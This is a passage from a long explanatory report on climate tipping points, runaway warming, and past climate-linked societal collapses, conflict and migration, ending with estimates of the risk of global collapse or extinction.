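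| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4 (1.4–8) | 50 (15–300) | −0.5 |
| Northern forest, dieback in the south | 4 (1.4–5) | 100 (50 or more) | −0.18 |
| Northern forest, spread into tundra | 4 (1.5–7.2) | 100 (40 or more) | +0.14 |
| Arctic winter sea ice | 6.3 (4.5–8.7) | 20 (10–100) | +0.6 |

Some of these thresholds come from climate models in which a system changes abruptly, and others from evidence that it changed abruptly in the past. The evidence often conflicts. The Amazon died back in two older climate models, at 2.5 and 6.2 degrees, but newer models mostly don't show this. The Atlantic circulation collapsed in two models, at 1.4 to 2.5 degrees, and declined gradually in the rest. However, the IPCC thinks such models make the circulation unrealistically stable. Armstrong McKay and colleagues weighed evidence like this and chose a best estimate for each threshold using what they call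 subjective expert judgement. They have low confidence in their thresholds for the Amazon, the northern forests, permafrost collapse and the Atlantic circulation.

"Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points" (2022) calls tipping "likely" once warming passes the central estimate of the threshold and "possible" once it passes the lowest estimate. "Likely" in this paper therefore means closer to even odds than to the IPCC's definition of at least 66 percent.

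The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* updates the list, and not all of its revisions are more alarming. It lowers the bottom of the Amazon's range from 2 degrees to 1.5. It also concludes that permafrost tips region by region, with no single global threshold, and that the evidence is too weak to decide whether Arctic winter sea ice has a tipping point.

Counts of tipping points need to be read with care. PIK's *Global warming must peak below 2°C to limit tipping point risks* (2026) said that the world could reach up to eight below 2 degrees. The eight in the Exeter report include the Atlantic circulation, but the report still gives a range of 1.4 to 8 degrees for its threshold. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks*, an online summary of the same report, puts that threshold at "likely" around 2 degrees, which is hard to reconcile with the range.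 By the report's own more cautious calculation, it is about as likely as not that five systems tip if warming stabilises at 2 degrees, and likely that eight do if it stabilises at 3 degrees.

The risk of tipping depends on how long warming stays above a threshold as well as how high it peaks. By a mathematical rule in the Exeter report, doubling the time above the threshold means the overshoot must be only a quarter as large to keep the risk the same. If an ice sheet could survive 0.4 degrees above its threshold for 50 years, it could survive only 0.1 degrees for 100 years. Coral reefs and the Labrador Sea respond so fast that keeping an overshoot short would help them little. *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements* (Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues, 2026) concludes that warming should peak below 2 degrees, return below 1.5 this century and then fall to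 about 1.

### Thawing permafrost

Frozen northern soils hold about 1,035 billion tonnes of carbon, somewhat more than the air does. When the soil thaws, microbes break down the old plant matter in it and release carbon dioxide, or methane where the ground is waterlogged.

Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate that abrupt thaw, in which slopes slump or lakes form, releases about 10 billion tonnes of carbon by 2100 for each degree of global warming. They put this at half the release from gradual thaw, which must therefore be about 20 billion tonnes, or 73 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 0.45 degrees per 1,000 billion tonnes:

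0.45 × 73 / 1,000 ≈ 0.03 degrees for each degree of warming

By their estimates, abrupt thaw adds another 0.04 degrees per degree of warming by 2100 and 0.11 by 2300. These figures include methane and are higher than the simple conversion would give. Together, gradual and abrupt thaw have a gain of about 0.07 this century, enough to turn 3 degrees of warming into 3.2.

Estimates of carbon emissions from permafrost are highly uncertain. Estimates of how much abrupt thaw increases these emissions range from 40 to 100 percent, and current full climate models leave it out. Wildfires and deep lake sediments may also release more carbon than researchers have assumed. But permafrost would have to release far more than any of these estimates to match human emissions. In one set of simulations that the University of Exeter team cites, permafrost emits 0.3 to 0.7 billion tonnes of carbon a year, while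 fossil fuels now emit about 10 billion.

A faster collapse of permafrost might begin at around 4 degrees. Some carbon-rich soils could dry out abruptly, and heat from microbes feeding in them could then thaw more of the ground. Researchers call this a "compost bomb". It might release 125 to 250 billion tonnes of carbon within decades and add 0.2 to 0.4 degrees, or 5 to 10 percent, to the 4 degrees of warming. Armstrong McKay describes this as "a strong but not a runaway feedback".

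### The Amazon

About a third of the rain in the Amazon basin comes from water that the rainforest's trees draw from the soil and release into the air. When drought, fire or farming destroys trees, the forest downwind gets less rain and may lose trees too. Grass then spreads and burns easily, and the fires keep the trees from returning. About 40 percent of the forest grows where either forest or savanna could persist, according to Armstrong McKay and colleagues.

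People have cleared about 17 percent of the Amazon rainforest since the 1970s, and clearing more would make it much more sensitive to warming. In modelling by Wunderling and colleagues, which the University of Exeter team cites, regional dieback begins at 3.7 to 4 degrees if no more forest is cut, but at 1.5 to 1.9 degrees if deforestation reaches 22 to 28 percent. Results from other models vary widely. Of 12 models run to the year 2300, nine showed some dieback, beginning anywhere from 1.5 to 10.2 degrees.

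Losing 40 percent of the Amazon rainforest would release about 30 billion tonnes of carbon, which is less than three years of today's carbon dioxide emissions, and would raise global temperature by about 0.1 degrees. The damage would be far greater in South America, where the region could warm by a further 0.4 to 2 degrees and lose rain that its farms depend on, and many species would disappear. Halting deforestation may protect the Amazon as much as avoiding a degree or two of warming would.

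### The Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north near the surface. Around Greenland the water cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and flows back south at depth. The flow helps sustain itself because it brings the salt that makes northern water dense. Extra rain and meltwater dilute the salt, and if the flow weakens too much, it may no longer bring enough salt to recover. Evidence from past climates shows that the AMOC has switched abruptly between strong and weak states many times.

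In 2019 the IPCC considered a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation this century very unlikely, and in 2021 it changed this to unlikely. Since then Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) and van Westen and colleagues (2024) have found warning signs that could mean a collapse begins within decades. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen looked for statistical signs, because a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from disturbances, which makes its fluctuations larger and longer. Van Westen's group used a physical measure of how the circulation transports salt, and concluded that the circulation has become less stable over the past 40 years.

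Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) questioned whether statistical signs can predict when the Atlantic overturning circulation will collapse, and Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warned that these signs can raise false alarms. Researchers also disagree about whether the circulation has weakened. Some reconstructions show a decline of about 15 percent over 50 years, but Terhaar and colleagues (2025) found no decline over 60 years, based on the exchange of heat between sea and air.

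The dispute is partly about what counts as a collapse. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that in models, winds over the Southern Ocean keep pulling deep water to the surface, which sustains a weak Atlantic flow even under extreme warming. But Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) ran longer simulations and found that flows this weak resemble what remains after a collapse. Either way, people around the North Atlantic would feel the loss of heat.

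Hansen thinks the Atlantic overturning circulation could shut down within decades, and the University of Exeter team can't rule out that it has already passed its tipping point. Both views are defensible, and so is the view that the circulation will only weaken this century. Estimates of the warming that would trigger a collapse range from 1.4 to 8 degrees, which is too wide for anyone to give a reliable probability of collapse at 2 degrees, or even at 4.

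The sinking of water in the Labrador and Irminger Seas could also fail separately and much sooner. In an analysis by Terpstra and colleagues (2025), 24 of 57 models showed an abrupt weakening there, typically at about 1.5 degrees of warming. Such a weakening would cool the region by about 3 degrees within a decade or so.

Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate that if the whole Atlantic overturning circulation collapsed, the world would cool by about 0.5 degrees and parts of the North Atlantic region by 4 to 10 degrees. Human-caused warming has made European summers about 2.5 degrees hotter, so the parts of Europe that cooled most would be colder than before industrialisation. Northwestern Europe would have much harsher winters. Tropical rain would shift south, weakening the West African monsoon and drying the Sahel.

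The University of Exeter team expects lower harvests as a result. Northern Europe would probably lose the longer growing season that warming is expected to bring, but it is rich enough to import food. Farmers in the Sahel would get less rain and still face a hotter climate than today's, because the cooling is concentrated in the north. Projections of gradual warming omit these effects, which is a good reason not to treat them as a worst case for food.

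### The hothouse argument

Will Steffen and colleagues argued in 2018 that feedbacks and tipping elements could together commit the planet to a "hothouse Earth". *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory*, by Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, restated the argument in February 2026. Its co-authors include Rockström and Schellnhuber, whose remarks about carrying capacity are the basis for some claims of billions of deaths.

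Ripple and colleagues distinguish a hothouse trajectory from a hothouse state. The state is a possible far future of extreme heat and much higher seas. The trajectory is a path on which feedbacks have passed a point of no return, so temperatures end up substantially higher even if people later cut emissions. The world could be on that path long before it became extremely hot. Ripple and colleagues don't claim that it already is, or that 2 degrees of warming would put it there. They say the thresholds aren't precisely known, and that this uncertainty is a reason to cut emissions now.

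Ripple and colleagues describe how one change could lead to another. In their example, meltwater from Greenland weakens the Atlantic circulation, which shifts the tropical rain belts and dries part of the Amazon, and the dying forest releases carbon. Most known links between tipping elements make tipping more likely, but this example is weaker than it looks because, as they report in their supplement, a weaker Atlantic circulation probably brings more rain to the southern Amazon, although the north may dry.

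Critics mainly object that popular accounts overstate the speed and size of the feedbacks. climatetippingpoints.info calls 2 degrees a precautionary boundary and notes that most of the feedbacks are slow, leading to a hothouse by about 3000, not 2100. Some online lists of feedbacks claim that the world is already committed to 3 degrees or more by around 2030, but many of their entries are "excessive, double-counted, or happen far slower than claimed".

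The table below uses Armstrong McKay and colleagues' figures to test how far a cascade might go. The calculation starts at 2 or 4 degrees, adds the warming from every element past its threshold, including the ice sheets, and repeats at the new temperature until no more elements tip. It uses the highest estimate of each element's warming and leaves out elements that cool the planet.

| Human-caused warming | Final warming, central thresholds | Final warming, lowest thresholds |
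|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | about 2.6 | about 3.5 |
| 4 degrees | just under 6 | about 7 |

The cascade stops in every case. It would also be slow, because the ice sheets take centuries to many thousands of years to melt, and the permafrost estimates extend to 2300. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation would offset about half a degree of warming. But the sum excludes further weakening of the forests and oceans that absorb carbon, and it is based on fixed thresholds, although tipping one element can lower the threshold of another.

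At 2 degrees, the known tipping elements would add about half a degree on central estimates, mostly long after 2100. Human emissions would still determine most of the warming. The hothouse argument is stronger at 4 degrees, where an unlucky combination could eventually bring the world to temperatures that people could otherwise reach only by burning fossil fuels for centuries.

Ripple and colleagues also cite a much larger long-term response of about 8 degrees for each doubling of carbon dioxide, based on geological records of temperature and carbon dioxide. At today's 425 ppm, that would eventually mean nearly 5 degrees of warming. But this figure includes the effects of changes in ice sheets and vegetation over very long periods, and it applies only if the concentration stays at 425 ppm throughout.

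### The loss of low clouds

In 2019 Tapio Schneider and colleagues published the cloud model behind the figure of 8 degrees. Low cloud decks cover large areas of the subtropical ocean and reflect a lot of sunlight. The cloud tops lose heat to the sky, and the cooled air sinks and stirs up moist air from the sea, which keeps the deck supplied with water. More greenhouse gas above the clouds slows this heat loss. In the model, the deck eventually breaks into scattered clouds, the sea absorbs more sunlight, and the Earth warms by about 8 degrees more.

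Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate that stratocumulus clouds would break up beyond about 6 degrees of warming. If climate sensitivity is 3 degrees, that much warming requires roughly 1,100 ppm of carbon dioxide, which people could reach only on an emissions path like the High extension.

The model simulates the clouds over a small patch of ocean in detail but represents the rest of the climate crudely. Real winds and ocean currents might protect the clouds or break them up sooner. Armstrong McKay and colleagues found the break-up in only one model and left it off their list of tipping elements because the evidence was so limited. The break-up is a serious hypothesis about a world at 6 degrees and the best-known physical route from there to extreme heat, but it has no bearing on whether warming runs away at 2 degrees.

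### Why the Earth won't become Venus

Venus's atmosphere is 96 percent carbon dioxide, and its surface pressure is 90 times Earth's. Its greenhouse effect raises the surface temperature by about 500 degrees. Venus probably once had an ocean. As the planet heated up, water vapour rose high enough for sunlight to split it, and the hydrogen escaped into space. Without an ocean or rain, the planet could no longer lock carbon dioxide into rock, so the gas from its interior built up in the air.

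Runaway warming would require the air to hold so much water vapour that the Earth could not shed the heat it absorbs from the sun, however hot the surface became. At present the air 10 to 15 kilometres up is colder than −60°C and freezes out nearly all the water before it can rise further. Hansen describes simulations in which this layer stops freezing out the water only after about ten doublings of carbon dioxide, or after the sun brightens by an equivalent amount, which will take two billion years. Burning all the fossil fuels in the ground would have the effect of about three doublings.

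Most feedbacks also run out of material. Melting sea ice stops adding to warming once the ice is gone, and thawing soil stops once it has lost its carbon. Only water vapour has a practically unlimited source, the ocean, but its effect is understood well enough to show that it can't cause a runaway by itself at these temperatures. Past climate supports this, since there was no runaway during the sudden warming 56 million years ago, when, as Skeptical Science points out, alligators and tortoises lived on Ellesmere Island in the Arctic.

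The feedback gain has reached 1 before, but in a much colder world. More than 600 million years ago, growing sea ice reflected so much sunlight that the cooling became self-sustaining, until ice covered the planet. When volcanic carbon dioxide melted the ice near the equator, the warming became self-sustaining too, until too little ice remained to keep it going.

Hansen is often quoted in support of a Venus-like future because he warned of one in his 2009 book, *Storms of My Grandchildren*. He now says the book mistook a failure of his climate model for runaway warming. The model had become more sensitive at high levels of carbon dioxide, and it broke down at 16 times the normal amount because some part of it no longer worked under such extreme conditions. A simpler version that could handle those conditions did not produce runaway warming.

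Hansen still uses the phrase "runaway climate", but since March 2026 he has defined it as a climate pushed past a "point of no return", where young people can no longer avoid devastating consequences. He mainly means the collapse of ice sheets and the resulting rise in sea level. That danger is real at 2 degrees, but it doesn't require temperatures to keep rising. He adds that it is no reason to panic, because the climate responds slowly enough to leave time to prevent it.

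## Past societies, war and migration

At 4 degrees of warming, heat, poor harvests and rising seas would do immense damage, but none of them alone seems likely to kill most of humanity. People who expect civilisation to collapse usually assume that this damage would also lead to wars, mass migration and the breakdown of states. Changes in climate have helped bring down some past societies, and hot years make conflict more likely today. But societies that faced the same drought or cold have fared very differently from one another, and the estimated effect of heat on conflict has shrunk as researchers have gathered more evidence.

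### The Classic Maya droughts

The Maya are probably the best-known case of a civilisation that drought is supposed to have destroyed. In the ninth and tenth centuries, people left many of the great Maya cities in the south of the Yucatán Peninsula. Kings stopped putting up dated monuments, and political power moved north.

James, Carolin and colleagues (2025), in *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico*, reconstructed rainfall from a stalagmite. The stalagmite grew about a millimetre a year in visible layers, and they took about a dozen samples from each layer. Water dripping into the cave contains more of the heavy form of oxygen when little rain falls, so the samples show whether a wet season failed. Between 871 and 1021 the researchers found eight droughts of three years or more. The longest lasted 13 years, from 929 to 942, compared with a maximum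 of 10 years in the region's written records for 1500–1900. Maize, beans and squash all fail if the rains do not come for a whole year, and in colonial times famines after such droughts killed an estimated 20 to 50 percent of the Maya population.

The droughts' dates fit the decline of Uxmal, a regional capital. Its last inscribed date is 907, in the middle of a run of three droughts, and its political system ended around 950, soon after the 13-year drought. But Chichén Itzá, which had much the same weather, flourished into the late 900s, possibly because its rulers could trade for maize and collect tribute from a wide area. It declined only in the following century, during an even more severe drought.

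The stalagmite record starts in 871, after the trouble further south had begun, and the evidence for drought in the south is mixed. In *Evidence for highly variable land use but a stable climate*, Gwinneth, Johnston and colleagues (2025) studied leaf waxes in lake mud at Itzan in Guatemala, in the area where some archaeologists think the collapse started. Itzan's population fell too, but the waxes show no drought. Gwinneth and colleagues suggest that drought elsewhere may have affected Itzan indirectly, through war and the loss of trade.

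In a rival model by the archaeologist Douglas Kennett and his team, farmers crowded into cities during hard times because cities offered irrigation works and protection from enemies. They left once the land around the cities had worn out and a better climate made the countryside more attractive. Kennett says in UC Santa Barbara's *Why Classic Maya cities rose and fell* that the biggest surprise was that people abandoned the cities as the climate improved. By contrast, *Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies* links the first signs of disintegration, between 700 and 800, to severe drought and rains that farmers could no longer predict. These accounts may apply to different cities or different decades, but they make it hard to believe that one long drought emptied the whole region.

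The Maya survived as a people, and millions live in the region today. A community in Belize got through the period by building on raised ground in a river wetland, according to *Maya Postclassic persistence in the Birds of Paradise Wetland Fields, Belize*. Factions in the later capital of Mayapan fought one another during droughts between 1400 and 1450, but *Drought-Induced Civil Conflict Among the Ancient Maya* finds that Maya political and economic structures endured until Europeans arrived.

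### The seventeenth-century crisis

The Little Ice Age was a cool period from roughly the fourteenth century to the nineteenth. During some of its coldest decades, in the 1600s, harvests failed across Europe and Asia and many governments faced revolt or civil war. Historians call this the General Crisis, and Geoffrey Parker has written the fullest account of climate's role in it. White, Collet and colleagues (2025), in *Climate, peace, and conflict—past and present*, think that cooling after volcanic eruptions in the 1640s and 1660s helps explain why separate crises coincided, and that extreme weather was often a key reason so many people died. They also report the historian Paul Warde's criticism that climate often plays only a limited part in Parker's explanations of particular revolts and wars.

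The Ottoman Empire had its crisis slightly earlier, and the steps from weather to revolt are unusually clear. *Modelling Climate and Societal Resilience in the Eastern Mediterranean* describes a drought from 1591 to 1596 that ruined harvests in Anatolia and the southern Balkans and caused famine. Cold winters and disease then killed much of the livestock. When the government demanded sheep from the depleted flocks, the provinces rebelled, and the revolt lasted until 1610. That demand was a political decision that another government might not have made. Famine, violence, flight and disease made one another worse, and parts of the empire lost half their people or more between the 1580s and the 1630s, but the empire survived for another three centuries.

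Other states fared very differently in the same cold period. China's Ming dynasty fell amid famine and epidemics, while the Dutch Republic prospered and its navy benefited from regional changes in the weather. In central Europe, villagers blamed witches for hailstorms and failed crops, and courts in weak states prosecuted more people for witchcraft after cold summers. Such accusations had little success in France or the Dutch Republic, where the authorities were stronger.

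*Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) compares England and France in a way that suggests climate alone does not explain political upheaval. Both countries had failed harvests, epidemics and political upheaval in the 1640s and 1650s. Between 1789 and 1870, when the climate was milder, France had a series of revolutions, while England had none despite having much the same weather.

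### The societies that didn't fall

Research on past collapses has a selection problem. Historians tend to pick a society that fell and look for a drought or cold spell around that time. Droughts are common and their dates are often uncertain, so historians can usually find one. To judge how dangerous droughts are, researchers also need to look at societies that had droughts and did not collapse.

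Degroot, Anchukaitis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a rigorous understanding of societal responses to climate change*, responded to the large literature on crises and collapses by examining populations that survived, and often thrived, under climatic pressure. They found five ways in which people did so: exploiting new opportunities, relying on energy sources that the weather did not disrupt, drawing on the resources of trade or empire, reforming their institutions, and moving away or changing how they lived. Trade and migration worked partly because conditions were better elsewhere. They would help less in a world 4 degrees warmer, where every region would be under strain, though not equally.

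Hoyer and colleagues have collected information on more than 150 past crises. China's Tang dynasty and Russia's Romanovs fell without any major environmental shock, while the Mughal Empire and medieval Japan's Ashikaga shogunate survived serious droughts. They think a shock is most dangerous when living standards are already falling, too many members of the elite are competing for power, and the government is short of money. This is plausible, but the database includes only crises, so we can't use it to tell how often societies got through droughts without much trouble.

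Statistical studies of preindustrial Europe and China avoid some of this problem by covering long periods, including peaceful years. White and colleagues report that these studies found significant links between cooling and war, but that the links weakened as states became more capable and farmers grew a wider range of crops. Such studies can overstate the role of climate if it affected only the timing of wars that would have happened anyway. They can also understate it by missing indirect effects, such as those of the Ottoman demand for sheep.

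### Hot years and violence

Economists study modern conflict much as they study deaths and economic output, by comparing hot and cool years in the same place. The leading reviews are by Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel. They measure heat in standard deviations, which show how unusual a year's temperature is for that place. For an African country, a year one standard deviation hotter than usual is about 0.4 degrees hotter.

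The table starts with results from *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2013) and *Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2015). The last row comes from *Climate change and conflict*, the same researchers' summary of their 2024 review of 80 studies. In 2013 they expected most places to warm by 2 to 4 standard deviations by 2050. The table uses that range to convert between the effect of one standard deviation and the total by 2050, and "about" marks the figures worked out backwards.

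| Review | Violence between individuals, per standard deviation | Conflict between groups, per standard deviation | Conflict between groups by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | +4% | +14% | +28 to 56% |
| 2015 | +2.4% | +11.3% | +23 to 45% |
| 2024 | about +1.9% | about +2.5% | +4.9 to 9.8% |

The three economists call the new estimates "somewhat smaller" than the old ones. For the same 2 to 4 standard deviations of warming, the estimated effect on group conflict is less than a quarter of what it was in 2015. Slides by Miguel (2025) give a similar figure for Africa, 3 to 5 percent per standard deviation across 20 studies. The effect is still statistically significant, according to the abstract of the 2024 review, *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*. These percentages are relative increases in an existing risk, so if a country has a 10 percent chance of civil conflict in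 a given year, a rise of 4.9 to 9.8 percent takes the chance to about 10.5 to 11 percent.

As with deaths and incomes, the effects of a hot year are an uncertain guide to those of a hotter climate. Conflict is also harder to trace to the weather, according to IGC, a centre for research on economic growth, because rebels take time to organise and may fight far from where the bad weather occurred. Policy and farming can also change how much the weather affects violence. In India, a scheme that guaranteed rural people paid work weakened the link between poor monsoons and rebel violence. A cash programme in Mexico weakened the link between heat and murder, but the benefit faded within five years. In China, droughts led to fewer peasant revolts once farmers had adopted the sweet potato, which tolerates dry weather.

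Critics say the whole field has a sampling problem. Researchers study countries with many battle deaths far more often than peaceful ones, and they prefer places where data are easy to get. Many have examined whether drought helped cause Syria's civil war, but few have asked why the same drought did not lead to civil war in Jordan or Lebanon. Hsiang, quoted in Political Violence at a Glance's *The Sophomore Curse*, replied that the critics alleged bias "without actually showing that anybody else who came before made an error". The criticism is strongest against studies of single wars. Large statistical studies include many peaceful years and places, so it applies less to them, but most of their data come from Africa and the results may not hold elsewhere.

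### What conflict experts expect at 2 and 4 degrees

Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, tried to settle the argument by interviewing 11 leading researchers, some of whom had disagreed with one another for years. Each interview lasted six to eight hours, and the group then met for two days. The study covered only organised armed conflict within countries.

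Their best estimates were that climate had influenced 3 to 20 percent of conflict risk over the past century. They ranked it well below poverty, weak government, inequality between groups and a recent history of war, and considered its influence the most uncertain of the 16 causes they compared. Hulme, in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, objects that the study conflates climate with climate change. The 3 to 20 percent includes the effects of ordinary droughts that would have happened without human-caused warming.

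On average, the experts thought climate had substantially increased the risk in 5 percent of past conflicts. They put the chance that climate would make conflict substantially more likely or more destructive at 13 percent with about 2 degrees of warming and 26 percent with about 4, if societies stayed as they are now. The 26 percent is neither the chance of war nor a predicted increase in the number of wars. Individual answers for 4 degrees ranged from 10 to 50 percent. The experts also thought there was a 57 percent chance that investment in preventing conflict could reduce the climate-related risk at 4 degrees, compared with 67 percent for conflicts so far.

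None of this covers war between states. White and colleagues say a consistent, direct link between climate and such wars is particularly hard to establish. A nuclear war in which climate played a part could kill far more people than any civil war, but no such war has happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the odds.

### People exposed and people who move

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) estimates that around 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by about 2070, compared with 30 million now. The estimate assumes fairly high emissions and fast population growth. Like the figures for the human climate niche, it counts the people exposed to these temperatures and does not predict how many would move.

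Claims of a billion climate migrants mostly come from adding together people who move for different reasons, or from treating counts of people in threatened countries as forecasts of migration. In 2007 the charity Christian Aid warned that a billion people could lose their homes by 2050, but it expected dams and other development projects to displace most of them. In 2020 the Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, counted 1.2 billion people in countries that it thought might be unable to cope with ecological threats by 2050. News reports often presented this count as a forecast of 1.2 billion refugees.

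The World Bank's *Groundswell* project compared modelled maps of future population with and without the effects of climate change on water, crops and the coast, and counted the difference as migrants. Its 2021 report projected that 44 to 216 million people across six regions would move within their own countries by 2050. These numbers exclude people who cross borders, and they depend heavily on assumptions about development and on how strongly past migration followed changes in water and harvests.

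Most people who move because of the weather stay in their own country. A short move costs less, and they can keep their language, legal rights and some contact with family and land. Many go home after a flood or storm. The poorest may not be able to leave, because a drought that ruins their harvest also leaves them without the money for a bus fare and a month's rent. A severe drought can therefore reduce long-distance migration from a poor area, and the people left behind may be in more danger than those who go.

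Migration can be a successful response. In the 1200s about 26,000 Pueblo farmers lived in the central Mesa Verde region of what is now the southwestern United States, according to *Consequences of climate-driven relocation in the Prehispanic US Southwest*. They left during a severe drought late that century, and their descendants still live in communities farther south. Even in this case, Hoyer and colleagues cite evidence that overpopulation and violence had weakened Pueblo societies before the drought began.

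Migration can also lead to fighting. When rains fail in the Sahel, herders bring their animals onto cropland earlier, and clashes with farmers become more likely. But Burke and colleagues report that this effect is weaker where herders are better represented in the national government. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's research review *Climate and Conflict* (2025) treats migration as one of several ways climate can lead to conflict and concludes that none makes violence inevitable.

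### How one failure could lead to another

The most serious argument for a worldwide collapse is that several systems could fail together. Kemp and colleagues call this "synchronous failure" and give the financial crisis of 2007–2008 as an example of trouble spreading across countries. A climate-driven failure might begin with poor harvests in several exporting regions. Exporters might then ban food exports, as Russia did in 2010, and some governments in importing countries might fall. Banks and insurers could suffer heavy losses at the same time, leaving states with less money to respond.

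Researchers know much more about the early steps than the later ones.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Heat and drought reduce harvests | Measured in field trials and harvest records |
| Several major harvests fail together | Modelled, with large differences between models |
| Export bans raise prices abroad | Observed, for example in 2010 |
| Hot years increase civil conflict | Measured, with a small average effect |
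| Climate damage causes a world financial crisis | Described, not measured |
| Failing states bring down their neighbours | Seen in regional wars, not measured for climate |
| Climate stress leads to nuclear war | Described, not measured |

For the second link, Kemp and colleagues cite an estimate that the yearly chance of losses above 10 percent in the four main maize regions rises from 7 percent at 2 degrees to 86 percent at 4. For states, they map projected heat in about 2070 against an index of how fragile governments are today, and the two overlap strikingly. The map also marks the capitals of countries with nuclear weapons. It is useful for seeing where trouble might start, but Kemp and colleagues call the index a "necessarily rough proxy", since nobody knows which governments will be fragile in fifty years. The overlap also can't show how likely one failure is to cause the next.

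The same connections can also limit the damage. Trade can make up for a single failed harvest, and in 2008 central banks and governments stopped the banking crisis from destroying the world economy. But connections can do more harm than good when many places are in trouble at once, so a very hot world could suffer more damage than its local disasters would cause separately.

### Comparing a few tenths of a degree with several degrees

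The global average temperature in the coldest decades of the Little Ice Age was probably only a few tenths of a degree lower than in the centuries before. Warming of 4 degrees would be about ten times as large a change, and warming of 8 degrees about twenty times. Kemp and colleagues write that the Earth has not stayed more than 2 degrees above its pre-industrial temperature for at least 2.6 million years, a period that began long before anyone farmed. If such a small change contributed to the deaths of half the people in parts of the Ottoman Empire, it is reasonable to fear much larger ones.

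Societies such as the Maya and the Ottomans suffered from droughts and cold winters that were severe locally but barely changed the global temperature. Most people grew their own food or bought it nearby, and they had no railways, vaccines or world grain market. The world has since warmed by 1.4 degrees, several times the global cooling of the Little Ice Age, yet famines kill far fewer people than they did a century ago. The number of deaths therefore doesn't rise in simple proportion to the change in temperature.

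This second argument is fairly convincing for 2 degrees, which is not far above today's warming. It gets weaker as the temperature rises, because no society has ever used wealth and trade to cope with 4 degrees, let alone 6 or 8. Mach and colleagues similarly warn against extrapolating from past conflicts, because people may reach limits to adaptation that no society has yet faced.

Past collapses were also regional. When Maya cities emptied, people elsewhere went on farming, trading and governing, and survivors could join them. History gives good reason to expect that severe warming would cause some states to fail, especially poor and divided ones in hot regions. But there is no past example of every region being in serious trouble at once, so history can't show at what temperature, if any, nearly all states would fail.

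## Estimates of the risk of collapse and extinction

No past collapse was worldwide, so nobody can estimate the chance of one by counting earlier cases. Researchers have to reason from what they know about heat, food and politics, and they reach very different conclusions. Kemp and colleagues think climate change could plausibly bring down societies across the world. John Halstead, in *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), puts the chance that climate change will end humanity's future at around 1 in 100,000. Part of the difference is that societies could collapse worldwide without ending humanity's future, but the researchers also disagree about the evidence.

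### What counts as collapse

Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022), in *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, define collapse as a society's loss of the capacity to govern, above all to keep people safe, uphold the law and provide basics such as food and water. They describe three scenarios, none of which they present as a prediction. In a local collapse, this loss happens in some vulnerable places while the rest of the world largely adapts. In a "broken world", collapses are widespread, and the surviving cities and governments are persistently short of food and water. In a global collapse, people have abandoned virtually all large cities, no working states remain, and the world's population has fallen significantly. They think a global collapse might start small and take a century or more.

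Kemp and colleagues also classify disasters by deaths. "Decimation" means losing at least 10 percent of the world's people within years or decades, or about 830 million today. A "global catastrophe" means losing 25 percent, or about 2.1 billion. Both terms require severe disruption of a critical system such as food. Kemp and colleagues call the thresholds partly arbitrary, but intend 10 percent to mark a loss with historical precedent and 25 percent to mark an unprecedented one.

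Philosophers often use a third term, existential catastrophe, for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It covers extinction and a collapse from which people never recover. The death of half of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt over three centuries. An estimate of existential risk can therefore be very low even when the chance of a billion deaths is much higher.

### The case for concern

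Kemp and colleagues give four reasons to take the risk of a global catastrophe seriously. Climate change played a part in earlier collapses and mass extinctions. It could trigger other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. Many smaller stresses could combine until several systems fail at once. Climate change could also leave people less able to recover from a disaster with another cause.

They call the last of these a latent risk, because it does no harm until something else goes wrong. Suppose governments were cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and a nuclear war or a financial collapse stopped the spraying. The warming that the particles had offset would return abruptly, just when survivors were least able to cope with it. Researchers who study one hazard at a time will miss this kind of risk.

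Climate alone rarely destroyed past societies. Steel and colleagues infer that if societies usually failed because of a combination of pressures, a modern one could also fail under conditions it might otherwise have adapted to. They also want researchers to study successful adaptation, which they say writers on collapse rarely do. Parts of Tokyo, for example, sank by as much as 4 metres during the twentieth century, according to Halstead, and people stayed and built defences.

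The small chance of very high warming matters because harm probably grows faster than temperature. If there were a 95 percent chance of warming that does one unit of harm and a 5 percent chance of warming that does fifty, the unlikely case would account for over 70 percent of the expected harm. A plan based only on the most likely warming would leave out that harm.

Kemp and colleagues somewhat exaggerate the chance of high climate sensitivity. They report an 18 percent chance that it is above 4.5 degrees, but the IPCC's likely range ends at 4 degrees, which leaves roughly a one-in-six chance of anything higher. Some older estimates gave extreme values an even greater chance. Halstead attributes this mainly to researchers assuming, before they looked at the evidence, that every sensitivity up to 10 or 20 degrees was equally likely.

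The shortage of research is easier to document. In a review that Kemp and colleagues cite, only 189 of 2,143 papers on climate and health had a dedicated discussion of extreme effects or of wider crises such as famine and conflict. None of the 14 special reports that the IPCC had published by 2022 was about catastrophic climate change. Kemp and colleagues hope that research on the subject would advance climate policy, as studies of nuclear winter advanced disarmament in the 1980s.

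In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues conclude that there is "ample evidence that climate change could become catastrophic", but they do not forecast deaths or give a probability of collapse or extinction at any temperature. Their least supported statement is that the world could enter "endgames" at even modest levels of warming, which they define as conditions where climate change becomes a plausible and significant contributor to the risk of extinction. They do not describe how modest warming would lead to human extinction.

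### The exchange over extreme scenarios

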